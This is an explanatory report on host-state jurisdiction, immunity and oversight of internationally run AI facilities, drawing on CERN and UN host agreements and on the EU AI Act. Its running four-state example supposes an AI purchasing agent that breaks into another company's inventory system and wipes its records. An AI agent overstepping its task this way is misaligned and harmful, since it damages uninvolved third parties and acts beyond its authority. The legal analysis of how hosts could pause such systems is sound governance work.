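# Governing multinational AI facilities under international treaties: host-state jurisdiction and oversight

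## What a multinational AI facility is and which rules could govern it

A multinational AI facility is an AI system that several states run together, along with the data centres, staff and model weights it needs. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The states would normally act through an international organisation, which would be the operator, meaning the body that runs the facility and decides what its AI systems do. The host state is the country where the machines are located, and a facility with sites in several countries has several host states.

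The arrangement raises three legal questions: whose law applies inside the facility, who may inspect or stop it, and who is responsible for harm. Existing law covers part of each question, but states wrote most of it for embassies, United Nations offices and laboratories, none of which runs software that can act in another country without a person directing each step.

No frontier AI facility, meaning one that builds or runs the most capable models, works this way yet. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research lab that seven states launched on 2 December 2026. Its legal body still needs approval, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. Other recent steps are further from this arrangement. CERN, the European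 particle physics laboratory, signed a statement of intent with the AI company Mistral to build a model for physics, with no budget disclosed (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). Twenty-nine countries have signed a treaty for an intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

### Where the parts of a facility can lie

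The parts of a multinational AI facility can easily be split across sites and countries, and each can fall under a different state's jurisdiction.

A facility's buildings and chips are its most expensive part and the hardest to move. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for a European institution, estimates that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres. It suggests that countries with a computing site might pay for their own infrastructure. A host that has paid for the building and supplies its electricity has considerable leverage, whatever the treaty's terms. The blueprint also separates the computing sites from a central hub for researchers, so the chips and the staff could have different hosts from the start.

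Unlike chips, weights are a file that the operator can keep copies of at several sites, so closing one site does not remove the model from the others. Staff need not be near the weights or the chips, so an engineer in one country can start a job on chips in another. The operator's seat is its legal address, where its governing bodies meet and formal responsibility rests.

Users can be anywhere, including in states that never joined the treaty. It can also be unclear who the operator is when they use a model. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the institution license its closed models to trusted companies instead of serving customers itself. A company that runs a licensed model for its own customers might then be the operator for that use, and it would have no international status.

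### An example with four states

Suppose a group of states sets up a body with its seat in State A and data centres in States B and C. During a purchasing task, one of the body's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) breaks into the inventory system of a company in State D and wipes the records. The agent is running in State B. The data centre in State C holds a second copy of the agent's weights, and the people with authority to switch it off work in State A.

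The company wants compensation, and State D's government wants to know that the agent has stopped. What they can get depends on the law of the states involved, the treaties those states have signed, and the organisation's governing bodies.

### Host-state law and the three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules, judge disputes, and enforce rules and judgments by physical means. Lawyers distinguish these three powers because international law limits each one differently. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) explains this distinction in its commentary on the Restatement, an influential American summary of foreign relations law.

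The limits on a state's power to make rules are loose. A state needs a "genuine connection" with what it regulates, usually through territory, nationality, national security or a crime that concerns all states. States B and C qualify because they host the machines, and State A qualifies because the managers are there. State D also has a claim, because the Restatement (reproduced on the open casebook platform H2O) recognises a state's power to regulate conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory". All four states could therefore validly regulate the same few minutes of computing.

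Courts have dealt with overlaps like this before. Ryngaert describes a 1993 case in which the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to reinsurers based in the United Kingdom because their conduct had hurt insurers in the United States. The court did so even though the reinsurers were already under a British competition regime.

There is no firm rule for deciding which state should give way. The 1987 edition of the Restatement held that international law requires a state to hold back where its claim would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 edition treats reasonableness only as a way of interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow the practice for it to count as custom, but argues that broader principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality, can still require restraint. It is also unclear how weak a connection can be and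 still support a state's claim. Ryngaert doubts that clearing a payment through an American bank account is enough to bring a foreign deal under American law. The same doubt would apply to a state whose only link with the agent was that some of the agent's traffic crossed a local server.

National courts also have wide freedom to hear cases about acts done abroad. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* that international law does not generally stop a state from trying such cases on its own territory. The 2018 Restatement goes further and takes the view that customary international law sets no limit here, while Ryngaert thinks it may set one. Immunity is a separate barrier and matters more for an international organisation.

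The law is strict about enforcement. The same 1927 judgment bars a state from exercising power "in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Even when American law covers a crime committed abroad, investigators need the host country's consent, or at least its acquiescence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016). A judge in State D might award the company damages, but State D's police could not enter the data centre in State B.

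State B's police are at the gate and could shut down the site. Its government also controls the power supply, the fibre cables, the road and the customs post where replacement chips arrive. State B may well have promised in a treaty to stay out, and breaking that promise would make it responsible to the organisation under international law. But by the time any tribunal met, the servers would be off or somebody would have copied the weights. Physical control of the site therefore matters even where the host has signed away most of its legal power. A host acting alone can stop its own site but perhaps not the whole system, because cutting the power in State B does not affect the copy in State C.

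### Treaties, immunity and waiver

An international organisation is a body that states create, normally by treaty, with a legal existence of its own. The UN's International Law Commission, a group of experts that drafts and codifies international law, has been working on a fuller definition. According to *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (Paparinskis, 2023), the drafters require legal personality, a founding treaty or similar instrument under international law, and at least one organ that can form a will separate from that of the members. Some of the experts found the word "will" unclear, and the final text was a compromise.

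Because of that last element, if an AI facility's governing board only passed on instructions from the member governments, a claimant might argue that no separate organisation exists and that the governments themselves should pay. The definition allows members other than states, but individuals and non-governmental organisations cannot found such a body. A group of AI companies therefore could not obtain international status by signing a charter among themselves.

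Legal personality means that the law treats the organisation as a person separate from its members. It can own the chips, sign the electricity contract and go to court in its own name. Its status in a particular country is set by a host agreement, a treaty between the organisation and the host state. The UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988) notes that governments have often used two UN conventions of the 1940s as a model when inviting a new organisation to set up its headquarters.

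The older of the two, which the United Nations (1946) adopted for itself, contains the main protections:

- The organisation and its property have immunity from "every form of legal process", wherever the property is and whoever holds it. National courts cannot hear a case against the organisation unless it agrees.
- Its premises and archives are inviolable, which means that host authorities may not enter or search them without consent. The archives include all documents that belong to the organisation or that it holds.
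- Officials have immunity for what they say and do in their official capacity, and not for their private lives. The most senior officials have fuller, diplomatic protection.
- The organisation can waive immunity, that is, give it up in a particular case. A waiver lets a court hear the claim but never extends to seizing property to satisfy the judgment.

The Secretary-General has both the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The clause on the organisation's own immunity imposes no such duty. If a host agreement copied these terms for an AI body, the company in State D might persuade the body to waive its immunity and win in court, but still be unable to have any servers seized.

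Lawyers usually call this protection functional immunity, meaning that the organisation is exempt from national courts to the extent its work requires. In practice, the protection is broader than the name suggests. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal*, a speech to the International Law Commission, cites the Commission's rapporteur for the point that most founding treaties promise functional immunity, while later agreements define it as immunity from every form of legal process, which most readers take as absolute. Development banks are the exception, because their founding instruments generally allow lawsuits and specify where a claimant can sue. States can therefore set up an international body that can be sued in ordinary courts, and they have done so where outsiders need to trust the body's contracts.

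Oyarzábal also notes that an organisation can sue a private party in national courts that cannot hear a claim against it, and that arbitration costs too much for most small claimants. The Commission has tried to address this imbalance in draft guidelines, which it adopted on first reading on 29 May 2026 (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). Under the guidelines, states are to respect immunity, including immunity from enforcement, because it protects the organisation's ability to work independently and effectively (Fife, *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, 2026). In return, organisations must provide some appropriate way to settle disputes with private parties. The guidelines are recommendations, and the duty they describe is to provide a process, without guaranteeing a result.

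The outcome in State D's courts depends largely on whether State D is a member of the organisation. A host agreement between the organisation and State B binds only those two. If State D has signed a treaty that grants the organisation immunity, its courts should dismiss the company's claim. If it has signed no such treaty, the organisation would have to argue that customary law gives it immunity everywhere, which is unsettled: Fife says that the Commission's commentary will discuss the status of immunity under customary law, "if any". An AI agent can easily cause damage in a country that has no agreement with its operator, so this gap is a bigger problem for an AI facility than for an organisation whose work stays inside its member states.

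Treaties can impose obligations as well as shield the operator. The founding treaty can limit what the facility may do, and host and member states remain bound by their other treaty duties when they take part in the project, including human rights obligations. States could also agree to outside inspection, as they have for nuclear material under the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring system, known as safeguards.

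### The organisation's own organs

Where immunity keeps national authorities out, the organisation mostly supervises itself. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* describes how CERN writes its own staff, financial and safety rules, and how a council of member-state representatives approves its budget and appoints its director-general. A similar council over an AI facility could decide which tasks agents may take on and could order a shutdown at every site at once, which no single host could do. Its weakness is that the governments on the council would have paid for the system and would want its results, while the company in State D would have no seat.

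### Four legal forms

A treaty organisation is only one way to run a joint facility, and the choice of form settles much of the host state's position before anyone negotiates the details.

| Legal form | What creates it | Law that governs it | Immunity from national courts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | A treaty between states | Its treaty and internal rules, with host law where these leave room | Usually broad, unless it waives | CERN |
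| EU consortium | An EU decision at the request of member states | EU law and its statutes, then the law of the state where it has its seat | Generally none | The planned body behind the European Future AI Initiative |
| Company under an intergovernmental treaty | Registration under national law, plus a treaty on how the states supervise it | National company, safety and liability law | Normally none | Urenco, which enriches uranium |
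| National laboratory with foreign partners | The host state's own law, plus partnership agreements | The host state's law | None at home; abroad it may share its state's immunity | Fermilab in the United States |

European writers disagree about which legal form suits a multinational AI facility. Petropoulos and colleagues commissioned a comparison of six existing institutions and favoured a joint undertaking, a public-private body under EU law similar to the consortium in the table. They argue that it can start work quickly, draw on both public and private money, and structure its governing board in many ways. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, while a treaty organisation usually takes years to set up. Hoos and Irgens, board members of a European confederation of AI laboratories, prefer a treaty organisation. They credit the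 treaty form with CERN's independence from industry, any single nation and the European Commission, and with its decades of funding. In an opinion article, they complain that the Commission has used the CERN name for programmes with none of these features.

Both arguments have force, but the choice of legal form also affects who can inspect the facility or sue its operator. If the facility is a national laboratory, the host's inspectors and courts have their ordinary powers, but the host might shut out the foreign partners or take the model weights. A treaty organisation is safer for the partners, but the host gives up most of its ordinary means of control. A registered company or an EU consortium leaves much more to local law. In the four-state example, the company in State D would probably find it easiest to sue an ordinary company and hardest to sue a treaty organisation.

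### What evidence there is

No multinational AI facility is in operation, so the evidence comes from related fields. Host agreements are the most direct source on what states will promise, but they were written for offices and laboratories, and they are no guide to how a government would behave if it thought a model on its territory was dangerous. AI, data and export-control laws were written mostly with companies in mind. Courts have ruled on many claims against international organisations, but those claims came from employees, contractors and victims of human decisions, and judges would have to stretch the reasoning to cover decisions by an autonomous agent.

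Shared science facilities have operated for decades with members, hosts and regulators on one site, but most of their hazards, such as radiation, stay near that site. Jointly owned nuclear fuel plants are more like a multinational AI facility in one respect, because the states involved shared a technology whose spread they feared. Nuclear inspectors have also long worked inside countries that might have something to hide, but they count and weigh physical material, which cannot be copied over a network as an AI model can.

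Technical tests examine AI hardware and software directly, though a method that works when the equipment's operator cooperates may fail against a host that wants to cheat. States have already set up joint computing projects and data embassies (servers that one state keeps in another under treaty protection), but these are recent and do not run frontier models. Published designs for a jointly run AI facility address its governance directly, but no government has yet put one into practice.

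## What host agreements say about premises, data and local law

In the four-state example, State B has promised in a host agreement to stay out of the data centre on its land. CERN's host agreements are especially useful for an AI facility because CERN's site crosses the border between Switzerland and France, so its treaties had to cover what two host states may do on the same site.

### The treaties behind CERN

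CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) leaves most of the detail to later agreements. Article IX gives CERN legal personality in every member state, but each state agrees separately with CERN on privileges and immunities, "if any". A state with a laboratory on its soil must also agree on rules for its "special relations" with CERN.

Switzerland was the first to sign a host agreement with CERN, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955). France became a host ten years later. According to Monteil's report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1966), CERN wanted to build a pair of storage rings and, for technical reasons, could put them only on the French side of the border. France leased CERN 40 hectares and signed a host agreement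 much like the Swiss one. On the same day, France and Switzerland divided authority over the site in the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse* (1965).

CERN had few formal privileges outside its two host states, Switzerland and France, until its *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004). In the CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities*, CERN's legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, traced the need for this treaty to the Large Hadron Collider. The collider has 1,232 large magnets, and more than twenty firms in some ten countries made the parts. Moving these parts across borders caused costly tax problems. An AI operator that ships chips between sites could face similar problems. The host states did not join the Protocol because their own agreements with CERN remain valid.

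The table compares two of these texts with the 1946 United Nations convention and FCDO's *Host Country Agreement* (2024), a treaty between the UK and the European Forest Institute, a research organisation. The UK agreement was not yet in force when the government presented it to Parliament in March 2024.

| Subject | CERN in Switzerland (1955) | CERN in other member states (2004) | United Nations (1946) | Forest Institute in the UK (2024) |
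|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Art. 1 | Art. 2 | Section 1 | Art. 3 |
| Entry to premises | Art. 3: only with consent | Art. 3: only with consent, presumed in a disaster | Section 3: premises inviolable, no exception | Art. 5: only with permission, presumed in an emergency |
| Archives | Art. 4 | Art. 4 | Section 4 | Arts. 1 and 5 |
| Lawsuits | Art. 6(1): immune unless CERN waives | Art. 5(1): immune for official activities, with exceptions | Section 2: immune unless the UN waives | Art. 4(1): immune for official activities, with exceptions |
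| Seizure of property | Art. 6(2): immune | Art. 5(2): immune, with exceptions | Sections 2 and 3: immune even after a waiver | Art. 4(2): immune, except for certain judgments and awards |
| Disputes with the host | Art. 28: three-member tribunal | Arts. 18–19: three-member tribunal | Section 30: International Court of Justice | Art. 17: three arbitrators |

Protections like these are now routine. A French ordinance (Journal officiel, 2022) contains a standard set covering an organisation's premises, property, archives, documents and correspondence.

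### Lawsuits and seizure

The 1955 agreement protects CERN from lawsuits of every kind. The two recent texts protect an organisation only for its official activities, which for CERN means those in its founding convention, including administration. If State D had joined a treaty worded like the 2004 Protocol, the company there could argue that no founding treaty authorises deleting an outside company's records. The organisation would answer that its agent was buying supplies, an ordinary administrative task, and did it badly. The wording does not settle whether a judge should consider the task or the harmful act when deciding if the activity was official.

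Both recent texts also list exceptions under which a court may hear a claim over an accident involving the organisation's vehicle, a counter-claim in a case the organisation brought, or a request to enforce an arbitration award. At CERN, the Council decides whether to waive immunity.

The vehicle exception is the closest existing model for harm by an AI agent. A pedestrian hit by a CERN van has no contract with CERN and never chose to deal with it, and the company in State D is in the same position. None of these agreements has an exception for software, but negotiators could add one for damage that a facility's agents do on other people's systems.

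A claimant who wins may still have to seize property to collect. CERN's Council, unlike the UN, may also waive the immunity of property. Article 5(1) of the 2004 Protocol lets a court enforce an arbitration award, but Article 5(2), which lists the cases in which property may be seized, omits awards. Read literally, the Protocol lets a court declare an award enforceable but still requires the Council's permission before the claimant can seize any property, such as a server. The UK agreement closes this gap by exempting certain awards and judgments from the ban on seizure.

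Article 16 of the 2004 Protocol requires CERN to provide alternatives to the courts. It must put an arbitration clause in its written contracts and provide a way of settling claims for damage, including claims by people who have no contract with it. Staff take complaints to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization. CERN also agreed, in letters exchanged with Switzerland in 1965, to insure its civil liability, which may help a small company more than access to a tribunal would.

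Article 13 of the Protocol creates a duty, much like the UN Secretary-General's, to waive the immunity of individual staff when that immunity would impede justice. Gröniger-Voss described CERN's approach more narrowly, telling the CERN Bulletin that it would consider waiver requests "solely from the perspective of the Organization's interest". A reader of the treaty alone would probably expect more waivers than this approach suggests. An AI agent would have no immunity of its own because it is not a member of staff.

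Hosts have also protected themselves from liability. Under Article 25 of the 1955 agreement, Switzerland bears no international responsibility for what CERN does on Swiss territory. The UK text also requires the Institute to cover the cost if a third party brings a claim against the UK over the Institute's acts. State D never signed State B's host agreement, so it could still bring a claim against State B, but it would have to show that State B itself had broken a duty under international law.

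### Local law still applies

An organisation with immunity from legal process is still bound by local law unless another provision exempts it, but local courts cannot enforce that law against it. If it later waives its immunity, a judge can apply the law to its earlier conduct. A tax exemption, by contrast, removes the duty itself, so CERN owes no direct taxes under Article 6 of the 2004 Protocol.

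Article 16 of the UK agreement requires the Institute and its staff to respect UK laws and regulations. CERN must cooperate with member states over policing, public health, workplace safety and the environment. On its site, Swiss law applies on the Swiss side and French law on the French side, except where the treaties provide otherwise. One exception is that CERN can write internal rules for its site in France, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (Taittinger, 1972), a report to the French Senate. Switzerland continues to make rules for CERN. A draft ordinance on Demokratis, a website for Swiss public consultations, sets out a federal planning procedure for CERN buildings that would significantly affect land or the environment.

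Suppose State B's parliament banned training runs above a certain size. Under clauses like these, the facility would break the law by starting such a run unless the host agreement made an exception, but no inspector could enter and no judge could impose a fine. State B would have to complain to the organisation and, if that failed, go to arbitration. The UK agreement gives each side two months to name an arbitrator, which is far too slow for a dispute about a model that is already running.

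Contractors do not share the immunity, so the host states prosecute offences by firms that wire or guard CERN's buildings. When a contract involves work on both sides of the border, CERN decides in advance where most of the work will take place, for example by counting workstations or the rooms to be serviced. The firm then follows that country's rules on minimum pay, working hours and safety until the contract ends. Labour inspectors from both countries may visit any part of the site to check compliance.

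This method would suit technicians who maintain chips in two countries, but not the computing itself, because an operator can move a job from State B to State C in moments. Even if State B could not regulate the operator directly, it would have some control because it could regulate the contractors that supply cooling, repairs or network connections.

### Hosts that are far apart

The SKA Observatory's geography is closer to the four-state example than CERN's is. It has its seat in the UK and its radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, so each host physically controls one part of the organisation and none can help another across a shared border. The UK government's *Multilateral Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* of the European Southern Observatory shows one way to arrange legal status across several countries. The member states share one protocol, and a separate agreement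 with Chile sets the observatory's status there.

The terms of separate host agreements can diverge. Taittinger explains that France revised its agreement with CERN in 1972 partly to avoid awkward differences from the Swiss terms. The revision also extended CERN's legal status from the land it leased to all of France. Differences would matter more for an AI facility, because an operator could store its most sensitive records in whichever host state protected them best. States A, B and C would therefore do well to negotiate their host agreements together.

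### Police, emergencies and national security

Swiss and French officers normally act only on their own side of CERN's site. In urgent cases, the police of one country may pursue an offence across the border inside the site, arrest a suspect and seize evidence, then hand both over to the other country's officers. They may use weapons only in self-defence. These rules apply between the two states, and the officers must still respect CERN's rights under its host agreements. CERN may not shelter people wanted by the courts. That clause covers only people, so a host that wanted similar help with a runaway AI agent or a stolen model would need new wording.

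The inviolable area is also smaller than the whole property. In the Swiss Federal Council's *Échange de lettres* (1973), Switzerland and CERN agreed that inviolability covers buildings, fenced land and underground installations. Under a similar rule, a substation or cooling plant outside an AI facility's fence would not count as inviolable land, but the ban on seizing or interfering with the organisation's property would still protect it.

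The UN convention and the 1955 Swiss agreement have no exception for emergencies. Later texts add one by presuming consent to entry. The 2004 Protocol does so for a "fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action" when there is no practicable way to ask first. The UK agreement extends the presumption to "other emergencies", but anyone who enters on that basis must leave immediately if the head of the office asks.

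CERN and its two hosts wrote fuller rules in the United Nations' *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016), a treaty on rescue operations. Host emergency services may enter on their own initiative after "a serious accident, a fire or other similar event" that requires immediate action and endangers people or a host's security. CERN normally commands the operation, but a host takes command if it considers that the emergency threatens its security. CERN must then make its expertise and equipment available.

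Most of these agreements also have a broader clause on national security. Article 26 of the 1955 agreement preserves Switzerland's right to take all useful precautions for its security, but Switzerland must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on how to protect CERN's interests. Article 15 of the 2004 Protocol is similar and also covers public order.

The UK's version is wider. Article 13 preserves the UK's right to take any measures that "it considers useful" for national security or law and order, without first consulting the Institute. Read alone, this could cancel much of the protection in the rest of the agreement. But Article 2 supports a narrower reading, because it requires the parties to interpret the whole text in light of the Institute's need to do its work. Arbitrators would have to reconcile the two articles.

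### Ending the agreement

Switzerland and CERN can each ask to revise the 1955 agreement and, if talks fail, end it with two years' notice. Monteil reports the same notice period for France. If either host agreement ended, the Franco-Swiss convention would end on the same day. The UK agreement ends only by mutual consent or after the Institute moves its office out of the country.

A two-year notice period protects a laboratory from sudden eviction, but an AI operator would need far less time to copy its weights to another country. If the host no longer trusted the facility, two years could be too long, because the operator might train several generations of models before the agreement ended.

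### Are weights, logs and user data archives?

Logs are the data most clearly covered, because they are the operator's records of what its systems have done, and each of these agreements protects an organisation's records or documents. The logs are also the best evidence of why the agent wiped the company's inventory, and State D's investigators would depend on the organisation to hand them over. The 2004 Protocol requires CERN to help with "the proper administration of justice", but that general duty does not give investigators a right to search.

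It is less certain whether model weights count as archives. Under the UK agreement they very probably would, because Article 1 defines archives to include "computer programmes" and discs containing data. The 2004 Protocol protects "all documents in whatever form". That wording is arguably broad enough to include weights, though one could object that a document records information for people to read, and nobody can read weights that way. If that objection succeeded, the operator could still argue that the weights were part of its property and assets, which are immune from seizure. The classification matters because the Protocol allows exceptions for property but none for archives.

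The protection extends to documents that an organisation holds but does not own, so a customer's files would be safe from a search while the operator had them, though the customer's own copy would not be protected. If a licensed company ran the model for its own clients, the logs would normally belong to that company, and local courts could order it to produce them.

Protection can follow a file onto somebody else's computer. The UN convention protects archives "wherever located", and the 2004 Protocol adds "by whomsoever held". On that wording, a copy of the weights in a commercial cloud would remain inviolable. There are three practical limits:

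- The protection may stop at a border. The UK agreement protects property "wherever located in the UK", so it would be no help with a server elsewhere.
- The organisation does not own a rented server. A court might let the cloud company's creditors take the machine, even if nobody could lawfully read the files on it.
- Rented space may not count as the organisation's premises. The UK agreement covers only buildings or parts of buildings used for official purposes "as agreed with the UK", so the Institute would need the government's agreement before it could treat a rented server room as its own.

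A cloud company may also receive a disclosure order from a country that has no treaty with the organisation. An operator that wants to rely on inviolability would be safer keeping its model weights on its own machines in its host states, or in a data embassy, where a treaty protects the servers.

### Could State B enter to stop a dangerous system?

State B could ask the organisation for permission, and the organisation would have little reason to refuse if it also wanted the agent stopped. If it did refuse, State B would need a clause that let it act without permission.

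An emergency clause would probably not justify entry in the four-state example, because the harm is lost records in another country and nobody in State B is in danger. The case for entry would be stronger if the agent had disabled a hospital's computers. Even then, arbitrators would have to decide whether a software failure is similar to a fire or a serious accident. The 2016 rescue agreement also requires that the event have "occurred", so it would not cover a model that testers consider dangerous but that has not yet caused damage.

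The national security clause is more promising for State B, because it covers precautions and leaves much of the judgment to the host. It does not mention harm to other states, so State B would have to explain how an attack on a company in State D threatened its own security, perhaps by saying that it feared retaliation. The clause also leaves open how far precautions may go. A draft radiation-safety agreement that CERN (2010) put to its Council mentions one possibility, a request that CERN suspend its facilities.

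State B might prefer to cut the power or the network connection from outside, which could breach the agreement even if no officer entered the premises. The 1955 agreement protects CERN's property from any kind of interference by a public authority. The UK agreement requires the host to make reasonable efforts to help the Institute obtain utilities and forbids it to intercept or interfere with official communications, which might include an agent's network traffic. The 1955 agreement is narrower on communications and bans only the censorship of those that are "duly authenticated", so an agent acting against its instructions might lose that protection. In most of these situations State B would rely on its security clause.

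A host agreement for an AI facility could avoid much of this argument by defining an AI emergency, naming the officials who can order a pause, and letting the host cut the power if the organisation does not respond within a set number of minutes. It could also provide for inspections from the start, as Article 3 of ITER's 2008 agreement with France does for a fusion project.

The treaty texts show little about how these clauses work in practice, but the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord sous forme d'échange de lettres* (2018) gives some detail on CERN. CERN's own fire and rescue service, with 57 staff, handles almost every emergency. French crews came four times in 2017, three times to help with fires and once with clean-up equipment. Although CERN had every reason to let them in, the three parties took from November 2013 to December 2016 to negotiate and sign the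 rules for rescue crews. A host trying to stop a model that the organisation wanted to keep running would have much less time and could not expect the same cooperation.

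## Whether AI, data and export-control laws reach an international operator

Because host agreements mostly leave local law in force, an international operator could have duties under a host's AI and data laws that no national authority can enforce. The European Union is a good test case because it has a detailed AI law and could well host such a facility. Suppose States B and C, where the data centres are located in the four-state example, are EU members.

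### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act applies directly in every member state. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the opening chapter of the Act as amended in July by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act covers any provider that releases an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It also covers deployers (those who use an AI system under their own authority) if they are in the EU. Providers and deployers elsewhere are covered when somebody uses their system's output in the EU. A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks, so the term includes any frontier model.

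An international organisation can be a provider, because the definition is not limited to companies. It also covers individuals, public authorities and any "other body" that builds a model or system and releases it under its own name, even free of charge.

Article 2(4) also suggests that the Act can cover international organisations. It exempts those that use AI in law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, provided they adequately protect people's fundamental rights. The paragraph describes these organisations as "falling within the scope of this Regulation", which would make little sense if every international organisation were already outside it. A lawyer for the operator could reply that the drafters were thinking about police cooperation and did not mean to settle the status of every treaty body. That may be right, but an AI laboratory would still need an exemption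 from elsewhere in the Act or from a treaty.

The Act does have wide exemptions for research, and how much of it applies depends on what the operator does with its models.

| What the operator does in the EU | Does the Act apply? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests a model before release | No, except for tests in real-world conditions | Art. 2(8) |
| Builds and uses a model only for scientific research | No | Art. 2(6) |
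| Runs its own AI agents, for example for purchasing | Yes for the agent, probably not for the general-purpose model behind it | Art. 3(10) and (11) |
| Licenses a model to companies | Yes, including the duties for general-purpose models | Art. 3(9) and (10) |
| Runs a system only for defence or national security | No | Art. 2(3) |

The July amendment did not change either research exemption, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption in Article 2(6) requires research to be a model's "sole purpose", so a physics model like the one CERN and Mistral plan could qualify, but a frontier model that also writes code for paying customers could not.

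The third row shows a gap in the Act. Using an agent inside the organisation counts as "putting into service", so the Act covers the purchasing agent in State B. But its heaviest duties on AI systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring and border control, and ordinary purchasing is not on the list. The duties on general-purpose models start only when a provider supplies the model to others "in the course of a commercial activity". A facility could therefore build a very capable model, run it internally for years and have very few duties under the Act. A private company could do the same, so the gap would remain even if the organisation had no immunity.

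If State D were in the EU and States B and C were not, coverage would depend on whether anyone used the agent's output in State D. The company there lost its records because of the output but did not use it in any ordinary sense.

### What a provider owes, and who could make it comply

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. "Serious harm to property" is one kind of serious incident, so the operator might have to report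 the wiped inventory if it had also put the model on the EU market.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines took effect only a year later, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Euronews reported the change that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An organisation with no sales could be fined up to €15 million, a small sum compared with the cost of its data centres.

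The Commission could do little more than ask an operator with full immunity to comply, because no national court could enforce an unpaid fine against it. The operator might still cooperate, since its member governments helped write the Act and a public refusal would embarrass them.

The Commission would have more success with companies that do business with the organisation. A business that licenses the model and sells a product built on it has no immunity, so regulators could order it to take the product off the market. That would reduce the organisation's income but would not stop the organisation from running the model for its own use.

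If State B promised the organisation an exemption from the AI Act, the Commission could also take State B to the EU's Court of Justice. An EU member cannot normally exempt anyone from EU law by signing a new treaty. Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects agreements the state made before 1958 or, if it joined later, before it joined, so a host agreement for an AI facility would come too late. The EU could avoid this conflict by joining the founding treaty or amending the Act.

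A facility with an EU legal form would have far weaker grounds for resisting the Act. The planned consortium behind the European Future AI Initiative, for example, would generally have no immunity, so the Commission could enforce the Act against it much as it would against a company.

### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, raises the same problem. CERN states on its privacy website that it processes personal data "solely in accordance with its internal legislation" and that no national jurisdiction applies to it. Anyone with a complaint must use CERN's internal procedures or, failing that, arbitration. CERN bases its rules on principles common in its member states and the EU, and it has appointed an in-house Data Privacy Adviser.

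CERN supports its position by quoting guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data regulators. The Board recalls that the GDPR applies "without prejudice to the provisions of international law", including the immunities of international organisations. This confirms that the GDPR does not override an immunity granted by treaty, but immunity alone does not remove an organisation's duties under the GDPR. To claim that those duties do not bind it at all, an organisation also needs a right to replace local law with its own rules. CERN has such a right for its site in France, but a new AI organisation would have to negotiate one.

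The difference matters to a patient in State B who discovers that the facility trained a model on their medical records. If a company ran the facility, the patient could complain to the national data regulator, which could order the company to stop and fine it. If an organisation in CERN's position ran it, the patient would complain to the organisation itself, and the dispute might go to arbitration.

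Regulators can still control some of the data before it reaches the facility. The GDPR treats sending personal data to an international organisation much like sending it to a country outside the EU. A hospital that wants to share records with the facility therefore needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as a Commission decision that the organisation protects data adequately or an agreement with binding safeguards. The hospital has no immunity, so its regulator can forbid the transfer. This control does not extend to data that the facility collects from the web itself.

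### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI and human rights comes from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Each party must take measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, provide for transparency and oversight, and ensure that somebody is accountable for harm. Parties have plenty of freedom in how they do this and, according to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), may rely on existing laws. The report also explains that the convention creates no new human rights.

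Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, a party can apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway chose the principles. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to private actors through the AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

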